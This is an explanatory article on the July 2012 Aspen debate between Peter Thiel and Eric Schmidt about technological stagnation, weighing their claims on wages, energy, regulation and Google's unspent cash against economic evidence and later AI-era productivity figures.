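# Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt's 2012 debate on technological stagnation

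## What was the debate, and what did each man bring to it?

On 16 July 2012 the investor Peter Thiel and Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, debated the benefits of technology at a dinner in Aspen, Colorado. The dinner was part of Brainstorm Tech, Fortune magazine's annual conference for technology executives and investors. Thiel said that progress had stalled almost everywhere outside computing, and that Google was holding tens of billions of dollars because it had no ideas left to spend them on. Schmidt said that progress was accelerating and that money was not what limited Google.

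Fortune billed the session as "Dinner and Debate with Eric Schmidt and Peter Thiel", the title Vella (2012) used for the video in *All of Brainstorm Tech in one place*. The moderator, Fortune journalist Adam Lashinsky, asked what good the technology industry does and what part Silicon Valley plays in it. He gave each man four or five minutes to open, let them argue, and then took questions from the floor. About 400 people attended the conference, according to Mehta (2012) in *36 of tech's most powerful disruptors*. Many of them were also thinking about that day's news that Marissa Mayer, a senior Google executive, had just become chief executive of Yahoo. Primack (2012), in *Google’s Schmidt*, describes catching Schmidt after he left the stage and getting little more than "she got a promotion".

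### The two men

*Transcript* (Barnett, 2012) includes Lashinsky's introductions and most of the debate that followed. Thiel had co-founded and run the online payments company PayPal and helped found the data-analysis company Palantir. He was the first investor in Facebook, and he had a hedge fund, Clarium Capital, and a venture capital firm, Founders Fund.

Founders Fund gave Thiel a stake in the argument. The manifesto on its website, *What happened to the future?*, names two aims, supporting technological development and earning outstanding returns, and says that the firm's partners and employees are together the largest investors in its funds. If other investors had given up on difficult engineering, a fund that still backed it had a selling point. CNET reported in 2011 that Founders Fund had invested in aerospace, robotics and biotechnology, but also in consumer internet companies such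 as Slide and Spotify. When a user posted the manifesto to Hacker News that July (clay, 2011, *What Happened to the Future?*), one reply argued that Thiel had asked for the trivial internet he was complaining about by investing in Facebook. Facebook was also a rival of Google, and on stage Thiel took a jab at Google for missing social networking.

He had also taken a position on universities. In May 2011 his foundation had announced its first 24 fellows, all under 20. It would give each of them $100,000, in effect to leave college and start companies.

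Lashinsky said Schmidt had looked after Google since the days when people said it needed adult supervision. By his account, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had since grown up, and Schmidt had time for other things. Schmidt still represented Google at the debate, and during his opening speech he held up an Android phone and the new Nexus 7 tablet and called this his ad for Google. Thiel could say what he liked about Google's money, but Schmidt had to answer as the chairman of a listed company.

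### The stagnation thesis before Aspen

The stagnation thesis is the claim that technological progress in rich countries, outside computing, has slowed sharply since about 1973. Thiel had been making the case for some time before he debated Schmidt. Its best-known line comes from the Founders Fund manifesto: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (Twitter then capped messages at 140 characters.) Lashinsky read the line out in Aspen, and Thiel agreed that it was his firm's. Thiel probably did not write it, since *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters* (Virani, 2013) names Bruce Gibney, a partner at Founders Fund, as the manifesto's author.

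Thiel's fullest statement of his view was "The End of the Future", an essay that National Review, a conservative American magazine, published on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*. Thiel begins by arguing that each scientific field takes half a lifetime to master, so nobody can compare progress in nanotechnology with progress in cryptography or string theory and add up the total. He therefore uses two substitutes for that direct comparison.

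Thiel relied partly on crude physical measures. Travel had become faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to cars and aircraft, but the trend reversed when the supersonic Concorde stopped flying in 2003. Grain yields had risen more slowly since 1980 than in the three decades before. Congress had promised in 1970 to beat cancer within six years.

The other substitute was economic. If technology is advancing, people ought to be getting richer, so if they are not, perhaps technology is not advancing much. Ngo and Nixon, who compiled Thiel's statements on progress, quote him as saying that economic numbers hold "indirect but important clues". He allowed that other factors might offset the gains. The date of 1973 comes from this argument. By his account, real wages, meaning wages adjusted for inflation, had been broadly flat since that year, when oil prices also quadrupled. He thought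 the gains from computers and the failure to find cheaper energy had roughly cancelled each other out. The thesis depends mainly on this inference from wages, which is also its easiest part to attack, since wages depend on much more than technology. Schmidt challenged it almost at once in Aspen.

The essay found readers well outside Silicon Valley. Pollack (2011), in *Whither Hence?*, thought it "a shade too gloomy, even for me"; the historian Niall Ferguson, in Newsweek's *The Pessimistic Billionaire*, called it "darkly powerful". The investor and journalist Andy Kessler argued with Thiel on a programme described in the Hoover Institution's *Peter Thiel and Andy Kessler on the state of technology and innovation*. Kessler held that innovation comes in waves and that another was about to begin. On that view, forty years of slow progress could be real but of little use in predicting the next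 ten.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and a friend of Thiel's, had published *The Great Stagnation* in the same year as the essay. Cowen argued that the rich countries had already picked the low-hanging fruit, and what remained was hard to reach. IEEE Spectrum's *Peter Thiel Says Google’s Not Really a Tech Company* attributes this explanation to Thiel as well, giving nuclear fusion and a cure for cancer as examples of what remained. In Aspen, though, Thiel gave a different explanation. He said that questions about causes always turn ideological, that he was a libertarian, and that in his view "the government has outlawed technology": drug approval cost too much, supersonic jets were too noisy to be legal, and nobody could build a nuclear power plant. Both explanations fit the same history, but they lead to different advice, since lifting regulation should bring progress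 back if regulation is the obstacle but will help much less if the easy discoveries are gone. Thiel had been less sure in the essay, at least about medicine, where he listed the regulator, the scientists and the complexity of human biology as possible causes without choosing between them.

### Bits, atoms and Moore's law

Thiel's case depends on a distinction between "bits", his word for software and computing, and "atoms", his word for physical technology (energy, transport and medicine). On stage he called the latter "the world of stuff". He granted that there had been enormous innovation in bits but complained about the lack of it in atoms.

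Thiel used "globalization" to mean spreading things that already work to more places. He said China, India, Africa and Latin America did not need to invent anything because they could copy. The United States, Western Europe and Japan had nobody left to copy, so they could only get richer through what he called vertical or intensive growth, which meant "doing fundamentally new things".

These definitions undercut much of Schmidt's opening speech. Schmidt had begun with a couple of billion people rising out of poverty in twenty or thirty years, and had himself credited globalization. By Thiel's definitions, that was a success of copying and didn't show whether there had been much new technology. But Thiel separated globalization from technology too sharply. He told the audience that the two had nothing whatsoever to do with each other, since ideas were already spreading in the nineteenth century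 by letter, book and telegraph, but the telegraph was itself one of that century's great new technologies.

Schmidt's key term was Moore's law, which Lashinsky asked him to explain. Schmidt said Gordon Moore stated it in 1965. In its later form, it holds that the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Schmidt expected this to continue for another decade or so before physical limits set in, and said that devices would therefore improve in price and performance by a factor of 10 or 20 "very, very rapidly". If performance per dollar keeps pace with density, it improves by a factor of 10 in a little under seven years and a factor of 20 in a little under nine. He then predicted that devices would act as a "perfect buddy", answering questions and suggesting things to do, and that genetic data would help people live extraordinarily long and productive lives.

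Thiel did not dispute Moore's law. He said it was good if you were a computer, but asked how good it was for human beings.

### The course of the evening

Schmidt opened by talking about poverty, access to information and Moore's law. Thiel replied that he did "a fantastic job as Google's minister of propaganda", which Schmidt said he would take as a compliment. Thiel then pointed to flat median wages and what he called a catastrophic failure of energy innovation. Schmidt blamed entitlement spending, bad government and an ageing population, and cited new materials and advanced manufacturing. They also discussed food prices and the Arab Spring, which Thiel attributed to hunger and Schmidt to oppressive governments that had failed to regulate the internet. When Lashinsky asked about how few people the new technology companies employed, Thiel brought up Google's cash and said Google was no longer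 a technology company. Schmidt responded by citing limits on hiring, real estate and regulation, and the success of the Chrome browser. Audience members asked about hardware, what Thiel would do differently, the appeal of Wall Street and the role of government. The discussion of government became an argument over higher education, which Thiel called a bubble that was making a generation into something like indentured servants. Schmidt replied that the only way to stay competitive was more education, and the audience applauded.

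Helft (2012), in *Thiel vs. Schmidt*, written the same night, treats that reply as the last word, although the transcript has some joking after it about how many liberal arts graduates the country needs. Reporters disagreed about both the mood and the winner. Helft wrote that the debate "got heated at times", while TechCrunch's *Peter Thiel To Eric Schmidt* described the tone as amiable and Truthdig's *Greed, Politics and the Impact of Technology* described it as shouty and blamed Thiel. Helft declined to name a winner. Mehta thought Thiel had the better lines but Schmidt won over the audience. *Thiel v. Schmidt* (2012), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen writes with a colleague, called the debate a knockout for Thiel. That verdict is unsurprising, since Cowen wrote *The Great Stagnation*.

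### How good the record is

Fortune posted what it called an unedited transcript online the next morning. It also posted video, and in May 2013 it rereleased the conversation as a podcast, which DuBois (2013) introduced. Most people quote the transcript, but the copy now on Fortune's website is missing lines, so one man often seems to answer himself, and some remarks appear under the wrong name.

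The longest known gap in the surviving transcript is Thiel's passage on energy, where he breaks off at the word "France" and Lashinsky makes a joke. Ngo and Nixon, citing the video, give what Thiel said about computers, oil prices and the "catastrophic failure of energy innovation". Helft quoted the same phrase that night, so there is little doubt that Thiel said it. Helft also reports that Thiel denied America had a demographic problem, but that denial is missing from the transcript.

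Fortune's text is missing more of Schmidt's words than Thiel's. When Lashinsky invited Schmidt to defend Google's investments, he first said "I think I'll just let his statement stand", a line that Marginal Revolution copied before it disappeared. A commenter there supplied another missing passage, in which Schmidt says that globalization and automation will shape the future, that both will show up in politics as a problem of jobs, and that the answer is education. Fortune has only the end of that passage, attached to the end of Thiel's speech about cash, so Thiel appears to say that something is true "as Peter says".

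Readers can catch other mistakes in the transcript only by following the argument. The transcript has Schmidt saying that the earlier forty years enjoyed "a huge technological tailwind" that has since gone, which is Thiel's thesis and the opposite of Schmidt's. A speech about rocket scientists who went to Wall Street because nobody would let them build rockets appears under Lashinsky's name, but it too must be Thiel's.

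Machine transcripts add to the confusion by attributing remarks to the wrong man. One website has two transcripts of the same six-minute clip, both titled *Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt debate the stagnation of technology*. The first attributes Thiel's complaint that the government has outlawed technology to Schmidt. In the second, Schmidt's opening speech is attributed to Thiel, as is the reply congratulating Schmidt on his propaganda.

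The long speeches on wages, cash and the limits on Google's growth are much the same in every account. The hardest passage to attribute begins by asking why Google does not spend its $50 billion, then mentions self-driving cars and the "propaganda ministry", and ends by praising Amazon as the only big technology company that reinvests all its profits. Marginal Revolution, following Fortune, attributes all of it to Lashinsky, the moderator, and Econlib (2012) repeated the attribution for the opening lines. The question may well be Lashinsky's, but the rest sounds like Thiel, who had made the propaganda joke earlier and whose next line begins with "But" and continues the same train of thought. Fortune's current copy no longer includes the passage and keeps only Schmidt's retort, "They make less profit than Google does", without indicating that he meant Amazon.

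## Had technological progress stalled?

Productivity growth in the United States slowed after 1973, so Thiel had the main fact right. But several of the numbers he gave in Aspen were wrong or badly inflated, and his explanation covers only part of the slowdown.

Thiel started from the premise that only technology makes life better in rich countries. He said American median wages had risen sixfold between 1932 and 1972 and then stayed flat for forty years. As in his essay, he blamed energy for cancelling out the gains from computing. In *Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt debate the stagnation of technology*, he puts oil at about $2 a barrel in 1973 and over $100 by 2012. He added that people travelled no faster than in about 1960 and that gains in food production had slowed. He thought the previous forty years were the best clue to the future.

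### Wages

Thiel's "factor of six" is too high for wages once they are adjusted for inflation. American factory workers earned about 44 cents an hour in 1932 and about $3.82 in 1972, nearly nine times as much, but consumer prices tripled over the same period, so their real hourly pay rose a little less than threefold. The change in the median wage is unknown because the government did not yet collect regular figures on it in 1932. Thiel may have been thinking of the whole economy, since total real output rose about six-and-a-half-fold, but the population also grew by two thirds.

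Starting the comparison in 1932, the bottom of the Depression, makes little difference for hourly pay. Prices had fallen about as fast as factory wages since 1929, so an hour's work still bought roughly what it had before the crash. The starting year matters much more for income per person, because about a quarter of the workforce had no job in 1932. Real output per person almost quadrupled between 1932 and 1972, but rose by a factor of only about 2.7 between 1929 and 1969.

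Thiel's case was stronger for the years after 1973. The average hourly pay of ordinary private-sector workers, adjusted for consumer prices, peaked around then and was still below that peak in 2012. The official series on median weekly earnings for full-time workers starts in 1979 and, adjusted for inflation, was almost exactly the same in 2012. Since the debate, the median has risen from $768 a week in 2012 to about $1,200 in 2025, a real gain of roughly 12%.

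Even so, forty years of flat pay don't show that technology stalled. American output per hour roughly doubled between 1973 and 2012, while typical pay did not grow. Some of the difference went to high earners and some to health insurance, which wage figures leave out. Counting benefits and taxes, the Congressional Budget Office found in 2011 that the income of the middle three fifths of households had grown by just under 40% between 1979 and 2007. By 2019 Thiel himself was blaming globalization for flat wages, which makes them a poorer measure of technological progress. Productivity is a better measure, and it still supports his case, but less strongly.

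### Energy, travel and food

Thiel's oil prices imply a fiftyfold rise, but he did not adjust them for inflation. Consumer prices rose about fivefold between 1973 and 2012, and the average price of oil in 1973 was over $3, so the real increase was between six- and sevenfold. The price of oil is also a poor measure of invention, because a cartel restricted supply in the 1970s and China's growth pushed up demand in the 2000s.

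Electricity prices would have been better evidence for Thiel's argument. The real price American households paid fell by more than 80% between 1932 and 1972, but in 2012 it was only slightly lower than in 1973, and that was still roughly true in 2025.

His forecast soon proved wrong. According to Barnett's transcript, when the discussion turned to new supplies of oil and gas, Thiel added "assuming fracking doesn't get outlawed" and said a ban was more likely. Federal and state governments mostly allowed fracking, American crude production more than doubled by 2025, and oil fell below $50 a barrel in early 2015. It averaged about $69 in 2025, roughly three times the 1973 price in real terms. Solar power changed even more. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Most of this large advance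 in physical technology came after Thiel had declared a catastrophic failure.

Thiel was right that air travel had stopped getting faster. Concorde carried only a tiny share of the world's passengers, but ordinary airliners cruise no faster now than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. However, Thiel told the audience he preferred to look at "quantity not quality", and by that measure air travel did well. Americans flew about five times as many domestic miles in 2010 as in 1970.

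Thiel said the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops and fertilizer, had doubled world food production in the 1950s and 1960s, and that progress in agriculture had since "decelerated dramatically". World cereal yields grew by about 2.5% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 1.6% a year from 1980 to 2012. The percentage fell because yields rose by about the same amount each year throughout, some 45 kilograms per hectare, while the total they were added to grew. Population growth was slowing as well, so the world needed smaller percentage gains to keep up.

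### Had government outlawed the world of stuff?

Thiel gave three examples of technology that government had outlawed, and each is partly right.

Thiel said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was "charging $1.3 billion per new drug". The FDA's fee for reviewing an application was then about $1.8 million. The $1.3 billion is an estimate of what companies spend on research, trials, failed drugs and capital. Regulation accounts for some of that spending, since regulators decide what a trial must prove. Jack Scannell and colleagues had shown in March 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They blamed cautious regulators, but also the difficulty of improving on the good, cheap drugs patients already had. This second explanation is closer to Cowen's than to Thiel's. The best later evidence for Thiel came in 2020, when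 the FDA authorized a Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

The US government did ban supersonic flight in 1973, but only for civil aircraft over American land. Concorde flew legally across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, when its operators retired it as uneconomic. The ban surely shrank the market for a successor. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it, so if Thiel was right to blame regulation, faster airliners should eventually follow.

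Thiel overstated his case most on nuclear power. In February 2012, five months before the debate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, its first such approval since 1978. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Building a reactor was legal but extremely expensive, and engineers and economists still disagree about how much of the expense comes from safety rules and how much from bad management and lost experience.

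Solar power fits Thiel's explanation worst. Government can hold back physical technology, but it paid for solar's progress. German subsidies created much of the early market, and Chinese industrial policy created much of the supply.

### Schmidt's case

Schmidt cited the couple of billion people who had left poverty, longer lives, and the prospect that almost everyone would soon have all the world's information in their own language. He also pointed to stronger, lighter materials in cars and to a "mini-boom" in advanced American manufacturing.

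Schmidt was broadly right that poverty had fallen, but his figure was high. By the World Bank's measure at the time, the number of people in extreme poverty fell by about a billion between 1990 and 2012. Counting people who rose above somewhat higher poverty lines would bring the total closer to his. His forecast about information has held up well. About a third of the world's population used the internet in 2012, and about three quarters did in 2025.

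Schmidt's claims about health and industry have held up less well. American life expectancy rose from 71.4 years in 1973 to 78.8 in 2012, but was only 79.0 in 2024. He also told Thiel that "drug addiction is lower", but deaths from drug overdoses had more than doubled since 1999 and would more than double again by 2022. The manufacturing boom does not show up in the productivity figures, as output per hour in American factories has barely risen since about 2010.

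Schmidt blamed the wage problem on entitlement spending, bad government and demographics. He said the forty good years had been a golden period because of a "demographic dividend", the boost a country gets when many of its people are of working age. The timing does not fit, because the baby boomers were children for much of the 1950s and 1960s, and the working-age share of the American population rose from about 1970 until the 2000s, during the years of flat wages. An ageing population can strain public budgets, as Schmidt said, but the oldest boomers turned 65 only in 2011, so ageing cannot explain what happened to pay in the 1980s.

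### Who was blaming politics?

Thiel thought Schmidt had effectively conceded the point with this explanation. If bad policy could hold wages down for forty years, then technology was no longer doing much to raise them. He said that America's political system was only "somewhat screwed up" and that a strong enough technology should have overcome its problems.

In the transcript, Schmidt makes nearly the same complaint in return, that Thiel was saying "technology doesn't matter, that it's all politics". The speaker labels may be swapped here, since Thiel says something very similar a few minutes later. The objection applies to both men, whoever made it. Both blamed bad government for stagnant wages, but Thiel thought it had caused them by stopping technological progress, while Schmidt thought technology was healthy.

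Thiel's retort contradicts his own view. He believed that a large failure in energy had offset large gains from computers, so he already accepted that wages could stay flat despite a powerful technology if something else counteracted it. Schmidt only had to blame policy instead of energy. An estimate of how much policy and energy had each contributed would have settled the matter, but neither man had one.

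They also disagreed about the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Thiel said food prices had risen by 30 to 50% and that people who had become "more hungry than scared" had revolted. He mockingly accused Schmidt of telling them to eat iPhones. Schmidt replied that the world could feed everybody and that governments were mismanaging food. He said the dictators had controlled telephones and television but had failed to regulate the internet. According to Helft, however, both men agreed that social media had played only a marginal part.

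Thiel had the price rise about right. World food prices rose by around a third in the year to early 2011, and wheat had roughly doubled since the previous summer. But drought in Russia and the export ban that followed caused much of the increase, along with American rules that diverted maize into fuel. A forty-year slowdown in farm technology can't explain a jump in prices within a single year. Prices also rose in many countries where no government was overthrown, so hunger alone doesn't explain the uprisings.

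### What economists have found

Official figures show output per hour in American business growing by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only about half that from 1973 to 1990. Growth recovered with the spread of computers and the internet, reaching about 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, and then fell back to about 1.5% until 2019. The slowdown was real, but Thiel's claim of forty flat years leaves out the long recovery. Had productivity kept growing at 2.8% after 1973, an hour's work in 2012 would have produced nearly 50% more than it did.

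Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has made the fullest case for the slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he measures progress by total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra capital and better-educated workers don't explain. It grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Growth picked up for a decade, then fell to 0.4%. Gordon thinks electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed life in ways that could happen only once. In his view, the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century was the exception and the slower growth since 1973 is closer to normal, which would explain the slowdown without Thiel's claim that new technologies were outlawed. Gordon also expects an ageing population and public debt to hold back growth, much as Schmidt did.

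In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb tried to measure directly how hard discovery is. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that since the 1930s the effective number of American researchers had risen by a factor of 23, while their productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

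"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that keeping Moore's law going came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This complicates both men's arguments. Schmidt had cited Moore's law as a sign of accelerating progress, and Thiel had held up computing as the exception to stagnation, but the chip industry was keeping up a steady pace by spending much more on research. The paper finds the same pattern in crops and medicine. If discovery is getting harder in computing as well as in the physical world, regulation of physical technologies can't be the whole cause of stagnation.

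Economic statistics certainly miss some of the value of free digital services such as search and maps, which improve life without adding much to measured output. This is the main argument against the claim that progress had stalled. But Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, showed in 2017 that the output lost to the slowdown since 2004 was far larger than any plausible value for those services, and that countries that used less information technology had slowed just as much.

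### Has AI ended the stagnation?

In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. But productivity figures do not yet show that AI has ended the stagnation. American output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than in the 2010s, but slower than in the years before 2007 and much slower than during the postwar boom.

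Productivity figures for shorter periods look more impressive but are less informative. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. Manufacturing productivity rose 0.3% on the same basis. A year earlier, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* had reported a rate of 4.9% amid heavy investment in AI, but the gain over twelve months was only 1.9%.

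Labor productivity growth has improved, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts it at 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, up from 2.0%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. That is about 0.7 percentage points faster than from 2007 to 2019. AI can explain only some of the improvement, since the cycle began before ChatGPT existed.

AI's effect could still become much larger. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and companies may now be spending time and money on AI that will pay off only after they change how they work. AI could also supply the ever-increasing research effort that Bloom and colleagues say growth requires. Thiel's distinction between bits and atoms is still a useful guide to where AI will show results first, because new drugs and reactors require laboratories and permits, while mathematical proofs don't.

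Schmidt has no doubt about the scale of the change. In his May 2026 speech at the University of Arizona, he said AI was "already accelerating research" and designing new molecules. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) reports him saying in October that the shift is bigger than any before it in computing, including the internet, and is not a bubble. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) reports his guess in the same interview that a company of 10,000 people has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", because AI can take over coordinating everyone else. If 8,000 people can do the work of 10,000, each produces 25% more. Spread over a decade, that would add more than two percentage points a year to productivity growth, enough to end the stagnation by any measure, provided the other 2,000 found work that was just as productive. Schmidt also has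 a large financial interest in AI. Fore reports that he owns about 1% of the AI company Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion.

Thiel expects less from AI than Schmidt does. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that AI was probably on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which had added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for ten or fifteen years. He was not sure this was enough to end the stagnation, and he doubted that a shortage of intelligence had held progress back. But he saw little else going on, and according to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considers AI the only promising way out. In March 2026 he was still talking about a "slowdown or even stagnation", according to the profile accompanying a transcript of *Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt debate the stagnation of technology*. The productivity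 figures so far are closer to his guess than to Schmidt's.

Thiel's explanation has changed more than his forecast. In 2012 he blamed particular rules. He now blames fear, which he says will bring to power the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would rule by talking about "existential risk nonstop". He told Douthat that the usual answer to such risks is "one-world governance", a remark quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. By the autumn of 2026 he was applying this argument to AI regulation in closed lectures in Nashville, where he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting public anxiety, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Economists have no way to test this newer explanation as they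 can test claims about the cost of a drug trial or a reactor.

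## Did Google's unspent cash show that it had run out of ideas?

Google had more money in 2012 than it could profitably use, as Thiel said, but he was wrong to conclude that it had no ideas, because its best ones were still very cheap to pursue. The AI systems that grew out of them now cost so much that Google has to borrow.

### Thiel's argument

Thiel made his case in pieces, between interruptions. Assembled from the transcripts on Barnett's page and Marginal Revolution, it runs as follows:

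1. If technology is accelerating, as Schmidt believes, there should be plenty of profitable things to invest in.
2. Interest rates are near zero, so cash earns nothing.
3. A company with good ideas would therefore invest all its money in them.
4. Google is holding "30, 40, 50 billion in cash".
5. So Google has no good ideas, or the law forbids it to act on them.

Thiel mostly argued that Google lacked ideas, but he allowed that "maybe it's a political problem". Either answer would count against Schmidt's optimism.

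Thiel also said that inflation was eroding the cash. At 2% inflation, $50 billion earning nothing loses about $1 billion of buying power a year. But Google kept most of the money in bonds and similar securities and earned roughly $700 million in interest in 2012, so its loss after inflation was probably a couple of hundred million dollars a year.

Thiel then argued that Google was no longer a technology company. He described it as a search engine using ten-year-old technology, and said that anyone who bought its shares was betting that nobody would invent better search. He compared it to a bank that takes in enormous amounts of cash, but said it couldn't pay a dividend because returning $30 billion to shareholders would mean admitting that it had stopped being a technology company. He said this was also why Microsoft couldn't return its money. But Microsoft had paid dividends since 2003,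 including a special dividend of $32 billion in 2004, and Apple had announced a dividend four months before the debate.

The weakest step in Thiel's argument is the claim that a company with good ideas would invest all its cash. Low interest rates don't make a risky project safe, and shareholders expect a return for bearing the risk. A company can also have an excellent idea that needs only a few people and a few million dollars.

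### Schmidt's replies

Schmidt at first let Thiel's statement stand. When Lashinsky pressed him, he said that companies like Google run into "limits that are not cash", and named recruiting, real estate and regulation. Thiel then called Google a search engine, and Schmidt pointed to the Chrome browser and the businesses that were reorganizing their work around Google's software. He added Android a little later, when someone in the audience asked about hardware.

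Google did face a limit on recruiting. According to Search Engine Watch (2012), it employed 34,311 people at the end of June, 1,234 more than three months earlier, excluding Motorola Mobility, the phone maker it had just bought. To spend its cash over five years on engineers who cost $300,000 a year each, Google would have needed nearly 29,000 of them, almost doubling its staff.

Google soon ran into the other limits too. Ten days after the debate it launched a fast internet service, Google Fiber, in Kansas City. Elsewhere it struggled to get permits and access to utility poles, and in 2016 it paused most of its expansion. In March 2026 it agreed to give up majority ownership of the business, according to the *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report from Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015.

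Schmidt explained why Google wasn't spending more, but never why it kept the remaining cash instead of returning it to shareholders.

Schmidt's list of products was a better answer to the charge that Google was only a search engine. Chrome had just become the most widely used browser by one common measure, though not by another, and Android passed a billion devices the following year. But neither made much money directly, and both steered people towards Google's search. Advertising brought in 96% of revenue outside Motorola in the second quarter of 2012, according to Google's *Form 10-Q* (2012). Thiel was right about where the money came from, although Google's engineers were also working on many other things.

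The praise of Amazon for reinvesting all its profits, which the transcript attributes to Lashinsky, is less damaging to Google than it sounds, because the contrast between the companies mostly shows how lucrative search was. Schmidt replied that Amazon made less profit. Profit is what remains after a company pays for research, so Amazon's was small partly because it spent so heavily. But Google spent more on research than Amazon did in 2012, about $6.8 billion against $4.6 billion, and still made a profit of more than $10 billion.

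### What Google was spending in 2012

Google held $49.3 billion in cash at the end of March 2012, the latest date with public figures, and $43.1 billion on 30 June. Thiel's range and the round $50 billion in the question put to Schmidt were therefore both accurate.

In the first half of the year Google spent $3.0 billion on research and development, 23% more than a year earlier. Its capital spending, on things like data centres and offices, fell from $1.8 billion to $1.4 billion. Its operations brought in $7.9 billion after paying for the research, so it had over $6.5 billion left after capital spending. This is better evidence for Thiel than the size of the cash pile, because Google was earning money much faster than it could find uses for it inside the company.

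Google also spent $9.9 billion on acquisitions in those six months, more than twice what it spent on research and capital investment combined. Nearly all of the acquisition money went to buy Motorola Mobility. But the purchase is weak evidence that Google had new ideas. Google largely wanted Motorola's patents, to defend Android against lawsuits, and within two years it had agreed to sell the phone business to Lenovo for $2.9 billion.

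A much better idea had appeared a few weeks before the debate. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), by Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford, described a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. They trained it on 10 million still images from YouTube without telling it what any of them contained. One of its units learned to respond strongly to cats, and others to human faces and bodies. The network had about a billion connections, and training it took three days on 16,000 processor cores. At ten cents per core per hour, a typical price for rented computing at the time, that comes to a little over $100,000. Neither man mentions the work in the transcript, although it was the best available answer to Thiel. Its low cost also shows why Google could have an important idea and still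 not know what to do with $43 billion.

### Tabarrok, Caplan and the other critics

Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on Marginal Revolution, thought the passage about cash was the "knockout punch". He called the "revealed preference of our technological leaders" the best and most depressing argument for stagnation. Economists use "revealed preference" for what people's choices show about their beliefs, whatever they say. In this case, Google was buying bonds while Schmidt talked about acceleration.

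Google's choice, however, is evidence only of what Google expected to earn on its next dollar. We can infer little from it about what a start-up or a drug company could have done with the same money. Others could also still use the money, because, as one of Tabarrok's readers pointed out, the financial system exists to turn cautious savings into riskier, longer-term lending. Tabarrok could have made a stronger argument from interest rates, which were near zero across the rich world. Such low rates suggest that savers everywhere were struggling to find good investments, although the financial crisis and the central banks' response to it had also pushed rates down.

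Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thought Schmidt was "pretty clearly stumped" and wrote an answer for him in Bet On It's *Thiel, Schmidt, and Consumption-Biased Technological Change*. In Caplan's version, Google still has ideas but is "out of ideas that we think will make money", because millions of people keep giving away wonderful inventions for free. He calls this consumption-biased technological change, in which a few workers create something of great value, consumers get it for almost nothing, and the official price index misses the benefit.

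Caplan is right to separate valuable ideas from profitable ones. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. But Caplan's explanation works only for digital goods. He challenged readers of Econlib, where the post first appeared, to think of something they wanted and use Google to find someone providing it for free. One replied with a list of things nobody was giving away, including supersonic air travel for the masses, colonies on the Moon, drugs that slow ageing and robots to do the housework. Google is also an awkward example, because it had become rich by giving search away and selling advertisements beside it.

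Caplan ended by saying that he would happily pay for a self-driving car, which Google was already developing. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began charging passengers in 2018 and by the end of 2025 was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. Google had a good idea that customers would pay for, but it needed most of a decade to make it work, and extra money in 2012 would probably not have sped that up much.

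IEEE Spectrum concluded that Schmidt "never really responded". That is a little harsh, since he did name three limits, but he never really explained why Google kept the money.

Readers of both blogs suggested that Google held so much cash because of tax, an explanation Schmidt could have given. The United States then taxed companies' foreign profits at up to 35%, less any foreign tax already paid, but only when they brought the money home. Google kept more than half its cash in foreign subsidiaries. It also owed about $6.2 billion in mid-2012, and a company with $43 billion in cash has little reason to borrow unless some of that cash is hard to use. Congress abolished most of this tax at the end of 2017. Alphabet's capital spending nearly doubled the next year, to $25 billion, and the amount it spent buying its own shares rose from about $5 billion in 2017 to $18 billion in 2019. Tax had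 evidently kept Google from using some of its cash, but much of what Alphabet then released went to shareholders rather than into new technology.

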